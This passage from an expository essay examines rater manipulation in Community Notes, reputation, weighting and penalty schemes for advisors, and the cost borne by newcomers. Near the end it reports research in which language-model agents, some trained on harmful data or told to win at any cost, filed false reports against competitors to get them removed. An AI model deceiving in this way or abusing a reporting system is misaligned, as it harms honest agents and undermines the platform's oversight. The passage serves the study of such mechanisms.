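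*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* also measured how many dishonest raters it would take to break the whole system. The researchers ran X's published code on simulated data, with 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters whose pattern of ratings matched the real one. They knew how helpful each simulated note was, so they could count the algorithm's mistakes. In a preliminary test where all 2,000 raters rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm missed only 1.3% of the helpful notes. With a realistic number of ratings, it missed at least 30% even though every rater was honest, and more than 80% when raters differed greatly in leniency.

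The researchers then added bad raters, who reversed their ratings of helpful notes:

| Bad raters | Share needed for a breakdown | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Act alone against any helpful note | About 12% | X shows no helpful notes, and every note it shows is unhelpful |
| Target helpful notes from one side | About 20% | Notes shown from that side fall from about 20% to 1%; the other side's are unaffected |
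| Target one side, when honest raters are also polarised or choose notes by viewpoint | As little as 5% | At least 90% of helpful notes from that side go unshown |

The rater filter fails at the same 12%, because bad raters then change the consensus used to judge them. The simulated raters followed fixed rules and had only one political dimension, so the exact thresholds may not apply to X. Twelve percent of X's raters would be about 138,000 people, which is a lot to recruit. Attacks that target one side are probably a more realistic danger, because people who share a viewpoint can act alike with little organisation.

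In March 2025 X began considering sudden bursts of ratings when deciding whether to delay a note. X can delay a doubtful note for at most 180 minutes, and the bridging formula still determines its status.

### The case for the design

X's *Introduction* argues that Community Notes isn't a popularity contest, and that contributors, not the company, decide which notes appear. It reports that professional reviewers in the pilot rated most notes highly for accuracy and rarely agreed that a note was inaccurate. People who saw a note were 20 to 40% less likely to agree with the substance of a misleading post than people who saw only the post. Mohammadi and colleagues' review supports some of this, citing substantial agreement between contributors and professional fact-checkers, and experiments in which notes made users 25 to 34% less likely to like or share a post.

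Critics focus on the notes that X doesn't show. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a report that users never saw 74% of the accurate notes about the 2024 US presidential election. They also cite an estimate that X takes an average of 15 hours to show a note, by which time a post has reached about 80% of its audience. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) analysed 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*. They attribute the missing notes on polarising topics to the system's design, because the two sides rarely agree on those topics.

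Jay Baxter, who led the original machine-learning work on the program, accepted that some posts go without a note because the two sides can't agree on one. In Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes*, he argued that a note without that agreement might not change many minds anyway. He added that the two sides often do agree on factual points, such as whether a video shows an older conflict. His argument applies better to persuading partisans than to informing readers who haven't yet taken a side. Those readers may want an accurate note even if half the raters dislike it.

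Meta and TikTok have adopted the same core algorithm for their own programs. A comment published by the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, criticized both companies for not releasing the kind of contributor data that X releases. Outsiders therefore can't check how many people take part, or whether a small group decides which notes appear.

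## Trade-offs between reputation, weight and penalties

Community Notes mainly uses a rater's record as a filter, whereas Gaur and colleagues combine reputation, weight and penalties. One verdict on a report changes both the advisor's reputation and the weight of its opinion, so a single false flag harms an honest advisor in several ways.

### Four advisors in one system

Suppose a system judges 20 reports from each of four advisors. Its test catches every lie but also flags some honest reports.

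- The ordinary advisor is always honest and has common tastes. The test flags one of its reports.
- The unusual advisor is also always honest, but its tastes differ from most buyers'. The test flags six of its reports.
- The patient liar gives 19 honest reports, one of which the test flags, and then lies about an expensive purchase.
- The re-registering liar lies every time and opens a new account after each lie.

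The system calculates reputation with the Beta formula, counting passed reports as good and flagged ones as bad. An advisor's opinion weight is the natural logarithm of (passed + 1) / (flagged + 1), which is zero for a newcomer. This weighting suits advisors who give yes-or-no answers and make independent mistakes. The system also awards 1 point for each passed report and deducts 3 points for each flagged one.

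| Advisor | Passed | Flagged | Reputation | Share of combined opinion | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19 | 1 | 0.91 | 46.9% | 16 |
| Unusual | 14 | 6 | 0.68 | 15.5% | −4 |
| Patient liar | 18 | 2 | 0.86 | 37.6% | 12 |
| Re-registering liar | 0 | 20, one per account | 0.50 in each new account | 0% | 0 in each new account |

The unusual advisor has never lied but ends with fewer points than either liar. Its lower reputation and weight are easier to defend, because its reports are a worse guide for most buyers. The patient liar loses only 4 points by lying: a penalty of 3 and the 1 point an honest report would probably have earned. It will accept any bribe worth more than those points and the influence it loses.

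The re-registering liar escapes every fine by abandoning its accounts. Its lies are harmless because its weight is zero, but an honest newcomer also has zero weight. If the system instead required a deposit of 3 points for each account, the liar would lose 60 points, but every honest newcomer would need a deposit too.

The table below sets the three mechanisms beside two rules that systems often add to them.

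| Rule | Who gains | Who is hurt | What the operator must observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor reputation | Ordinary advisors, and liars who build a record first | Honest advisors with unusual tastes | Whether each report was honest, or a substitute such as agreement with later outcomes |
| Opinion weight | Buyers on average, and advisors with long records | Newcomers, and buyers deceived by a trusted advisor | How each advisor's earlier reports turned out |
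| Penalty for dishonest advice | Buyers in markets with many liars | Honest advisors who often get flagged or are unsure | The verdicts, how often they are wrong, and something the advisor can't abandon |
| Low starting reputation | Established advisors, and buyers whom a returning liar would deceive | Every honest newcomer | The record attached to each account |
| Payment for answering | Honest advisors who are unsure | Whoever pays, and buyers if guessers join in | Who received a request and who answered |

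### When silence is safer than honest doubt

The unusual advisor has a 70% chance of passing the test. If it gains 1 point for passing and loses p for failing, its expected gain per report is 0.7 − 0.3p, which is negative when p exceeds about 2.3. At p = 3 it loses 0.2 points per report on average, or 4 points over 20 reports, so an advisor that understood this would submit no reports.

The same arithmetic applies to reputation in the 2012 model. With the model's penalty factor of 1.5, an honest advisor that fails the test 30% of the time needs about 390 reports on sales of 1,800 to rise from 0.38 to 0.9, while an advisor that never fails needs 102. With a penalty factor of 3, the first advisor's reputation would fall no matter how long it stayed honest.

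The principle that wrong advice is worse than no advice is hard to apply, because an advisor has to decide whether to report before it knows whether the report is right. Suppose an item costs 100 and is worth 120 to the buyer if it arrives. A buyer who wouldn't otherwise buy gains 20 from correct praise of the seller and loses 100 from mistaken praise. On average, praise therefore helps this buyer only if the advisor is more than 83% sure it is correct, which corresponds to p = 5.

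Warnings call for a smaller penalty than praise. A buyer who would otherwise buy saves 100 if a warning is correct and misses a gain of 20 if it is mistaken. A warning is therefore worth giving if the advisor thinks the chance of being cheated is more than 17%, which corresponds to p = 0.2. A single penalty of 3 for both would let through praise that is too doubtful and suppress warnings that the buyer needs.

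Unreliable advice is also more useful when combined. If five advisors are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time. A penalty that silences all five leaves the buyer without any advice.

Silence also gives liars more influence if only the honest advisors care about their records. Abdel Wahab and colleagues let unsure agents decline to answer, and recognised that liars could exploit this. Suppose six of ten advisors are honest, but three of the six are too unsure to answer. The four liars then outnumber the three honest advisors who do answer. If the system judges honesty by majority, it will flag those three as dishonest, which gives them a reason to stay silent next time.

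One remedy is to let advisors state a probability. If the system pays the difference between an advisor's quadratic score and that of a 50% forecast, an advisor who is 70% sure gains 0.08 on average by reporting 70%. This works only if someone can observe the outcome. It also doesn't help the unusual advisor, who may be quite sure of an opinion that most buyers won't share.

Software advisors may not respond to penalties in this way. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open language models (3 to 8 billion parameters) on short factual questions. Moon prompted each model to answer only if its chance of being right exceeded a threshold t, which is equivalent to a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. At t = 0.75, the models abstained 20% of the time on average. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average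 to 91%.

Larger penalties did not increase abstention. Raising the threshold t from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the penalty from 1 to 9, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with that line in the prompt and by 5.5 points without it. Moon also cites an earlier test in which four frontier models did abstain more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they still scored worse than a model that never answered.

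An operator can apply the threshold outside the model by estimating the model's confidence in each answer and withholding answers below the threshold. In Moon's tests, this clearly beat the abstention line at t = 0.5. But when Moon calibrated the estimates on one set of questions and used them on another, the method did worse than the abstention line at t = 0.75.

### Paying advisors to answer

A reward for every answer, whether it passes or fails, can get advisors who doubt their answers to answer again without weakening the penalty. It raises the average payoff, which determines whether they answer, but doesn't change the gap between the payoffs for passing and failing, which determines their incentive to be honest. The table shows the effect of adding this reward to the system that gives 1 point for a pass and takes 3 for a failure.

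| Payment for any answer | Payoff if passed | Payoff if flagged | Gap | Chance of passing needed to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | −3.0 | 4 | 75% |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | −2.8 | 4 | 70% |
| 1 | 2.0 | −2.0 | 4 | 50% |

*A Tunable Incentive Mechanism for Binary Aggregation Without Verification* (2026) sets out these two requirements separately. Honest reporting must give the advisor at least as high a payoff as the alternative, and that payoff must be at least zero after the advisor's costs. The baseline analysis assumes nobody outside the system gains from the report, so it leaves out bribes.

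A payment above 1 would reward people who answer at random. Smaller payments can also attract uninformed raters if most correct answers are the same. For example, the Community Notes rater who approves all notes without reading them, and passes about 71% of the time, would make a small profit from a payment of 0.2.

The duty to answer that Gaur and colleagues propose works as a payment in kind and suits buyers who regularly need each other's advice. A fine for silence would have the same effect on whether an advisor answers, but the advisor can avoid the fine by leaving.

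*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* suggests two other approaches for groups of AI agents, which made few voluntary reports on each other. A platform could occasionally require each agent to review another's actions to stay on the platform, or pay small bonuses for reports that prove accurate. The researchers warned that both would create new opportunities for abuse. A platform that requires reviews would also have to accept "I don't know" as an answer, so that uninformed agents aren't forced to guess.

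There is little evidence on how many honest raters take part, because participation figures such as eBay's count all ratings, honest or not. Rewards may also fail to reach honest critics. Prost designed a publishing network in which assessors put some of their own reputation at risk. In simulations on synthetic data, the system could rarely settle criticism because the necessary evidence was seldom available, so a critic whose reward depended on a settlement would seldom receive the reward.

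### Influence in a few hands

Weighting advisors by their records usually improves the combined opinion, though often only slightly. Suppose one advisor is right 90% of the time and four others are each right 70% of the time, with independent errors. Under the logarithmic weights, the buyer follows the best advisor unless all four others disagree. The combined opinion is then right 91.7% of the time, compared with 89.0% if every opinion counts equally.

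The buyer loses much more if the best advisor lies. The weighted opinion is then right only when all four other advisors are right, which happens 24% of the time, while an equal vote would still be right 65% of the time. Until the weights adjust, the equal vote does better overall if the best advisor's lies affect more than about 6% of the buyer's spending. An advisor who waits for an expensive purchase could reach that share with a single lie.

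Bribing one trusted advisor is also simpler than bribing three ordinary ones. Capping an advisor's influence, as Community Notes does, reduces both risks but gives up some of the gain from weighting.

Newcomers have the opposite problem. In the 2012 model, a newcomer needs 27 honest reports on sales of 1,800 to reach the reputed list, which could take a very long time because buyers ask strangers less and less often.

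The printed rules are even harsher, because they classify any advisor with a reputation above 0 and up to 0.15 as disreputable, and the buyer never asks disreputable advisors. A newcomer's first honest report on a sale of 1,800 raises its reputation to 0.018, which puts it on both the new and disreputable lists. It would avoid the disreputable list only if its first report concerned a sale of more than about 16,300. Gaur and colleagues presumably meant to exempt newcomers, since they also say that an advisor stays on the new list until its reputation passes 0.15.

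A buyer could build a track record for newcomers without trusting them. In this model b2 judges reports after it has bought, so it could ask newcomers every time and leave their reports out of the average until they had proved reliable.

### What newcomers pay

A low starting reputation discourages liars from returning under new names, because they would have to start again. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, showed that much of the burden unavoidably falls on honest newcomers. They modelled a large group whose members meet at random, with newcomers replacing some members after every round. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two cheats get 0. When a cheat meets a cooperator, the cheat gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1.

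If nobody can change names, everyone can cooperate, because a cheat's next partner will punish it. If members can change names freely, a cheat can return as a newcomer, and it loses nothing if others treat newcomers well. Friedman and Resnick's solution is for newcomers to "pay their dues". Established members sometimes cheat newcomers, who cooperate anyway, and everyone cooperates otherwise. To deter cheating, the loss from starting again must be at least the payoff of 1 gained by cheating, after allowing for the chance that the cheat leaves before bearing that loss.

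If 10% of members leave each round, established members have to cheat newcomers in about 58% of their meetings. A newcomer loses 1.05 on average in its first round and recovers about half of that by cheating later newcomers. The average payoff per round falls modestly, from 1 to 0.947, but the loss falls on members when they arrive, and those who leave early never recover their share.

Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large group whose members occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium does noticeably better than penalizing every newcomer. A returning cheat looks exactly like a real newcomer, so the group has to penalize both. Penalizing newcomers only after a round in which somebody cheated would help little, because in a large group somebody makes a mistake in almost every round.

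Reputation systems for advisors may do worse than the model, because newcomers' dues take the form of ignored advice. In the model, part of what a newcomer loses goes to established members. When a buyer ignores an honest newcomer, the newcomer loses influence, the buyer loses information and no one gains. Friedman and Resnick noted that schemes that start newcomers on low-stakes dealings are less efficient for the same reason. The influence limiter has the same drawback, since it also starts newcomers with almost no influence.

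An entry fee would replace the dues with money, but no single fee suits both rich and poor members. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, members stay for ten rounds on average, and money matters a hundred times less to rich members than to poor ones. The fee must be at least 111 to deter a rich cheat, but a poor member can expect to gain only about 10 from joining and so stays out.

Friedman and Resnick's preferred solution is a name that each person can get only once in a given community. An intermediary checks the person's real identity and certifies a pseudonym without seeing it. They compared this to signing the outside of a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, which copies the signature onto the hidden letter. Members can then trust newcomers who hold such a name, because a cheat can't get a second one. Somebody could still obtain several names by borrowing other people's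 identities.

Easily replaced names do more damage when members know less about each other. In Friedman and Resnick's model, members can see the whole history of play. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019), in *Robust Cooperation with First-Order Information*, assumed that members see only their current partner's own past actions. If members can also erase their records, cooperation is impossible in any strict equilibrium, meaning one in which each member does strictly worse by changing its behaviour.

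### Tests of combined systems

Few studies compare or combine these mechanisms in a single setting. Abdel Wahab and colleagues combined credibility weights, the option of silence and a reward for answering, and tested the system on data from the review site Epinions with 30% attackers. Its average error was 0.05 when attackers used fake accounts and 0.06 when they re-registered. When attackers gave honest advice first and then lied, the average error was 0.12, reaching 0.18 when they switched. A rival method that searches for the most trustworthy network of advisors had an error of 0.01 against that attack, but did worse against fake accounts, at 0.09. Abdel Wahab and colleagues didn't measure how much each part of their system contributed.

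*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* has the closest comparison with language-model agents. The agents marketed products, ran competing chatbots or fished a shared lake, and could report each other for breaking rules. The platform removed agents it found guilty. Half the agents were bad. Some were trained on harmful data unrelated to the task, and others had prompts that encouraged them to win at any cost or to abuse the reporting system. Even the agents trained on unrelated harmful data filed false reports against competitors in the marketing and chatbot settings.

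The researchers tested five rules in 12 combinations of setting and bad agent. A score of 1 means a rule removed good and bad agents at random, and higher scores are better.

| What the platform does with a report | Combinations in which it did best | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the accused agent without checking | 0 | 0.74 |
| Checks the report first | 2 | 0.92 |
| Checks it, and removes the reporter if it is false | 5 | 0.72 |
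| Weights reports by the reporter's reputation before checking | 1 | 1.25 |
| Does the same, with a larger loss of reputation for each further false report | 4 | 1.77 |

Removing false reporters worked best when bad agents lied constantly, but it also removed good agents that made honest mistakes. In one marketing test, it removed about twice as large a share of good agents as the last rule did, while removing the same share of bad ones. The last rule ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations, so it is the safer choice for an operator who doesn't know what kind of liars to expect.

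It wouldn't treat the four advisors fairly, though. Its formula is

reputation = (2 + valid) / (3 + valid + 1.5 × false × (false + 1))

where "valid" and "false" are the numbers of reports that the platform's check accepted and rejected. A newcomer starts at 0.67, and one report from an agent at that level is enough to trigger a check. After 20 reports, the ordinary advisor has 0.84, the patient liar 0.67 and the unusual advisor 0.20. The re-registering liar is back at 0.67 with every new account.

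The researchers proved that anyone who keeps filing a fixed share of false reports will end up with a reputation near zero. The formula can't distinguish lies from honest mistakes, so this also happens to honest agents who keep making mistakes. The reputation of an honest advisor with a 5% false-flag rate falls below a newcomer's after about 120 reports and reaches 0.20 after 1,000. The advisor would then do better to open a new account. The simulations lasted 15 rounds and had no re-entry, so they couldn't show this.

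Adding penalties would do more harm to honest agents wrongly flagged as dishonest. *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025) proposes that AI agents caught reporting dishonestly should lose their deposit, some of their reputation and their place in future joint work. Honest agents would gain reputation, credits and more tasks. Under this system, an honest agent could lose both its deposit and its future income because of one mistaken verdict.
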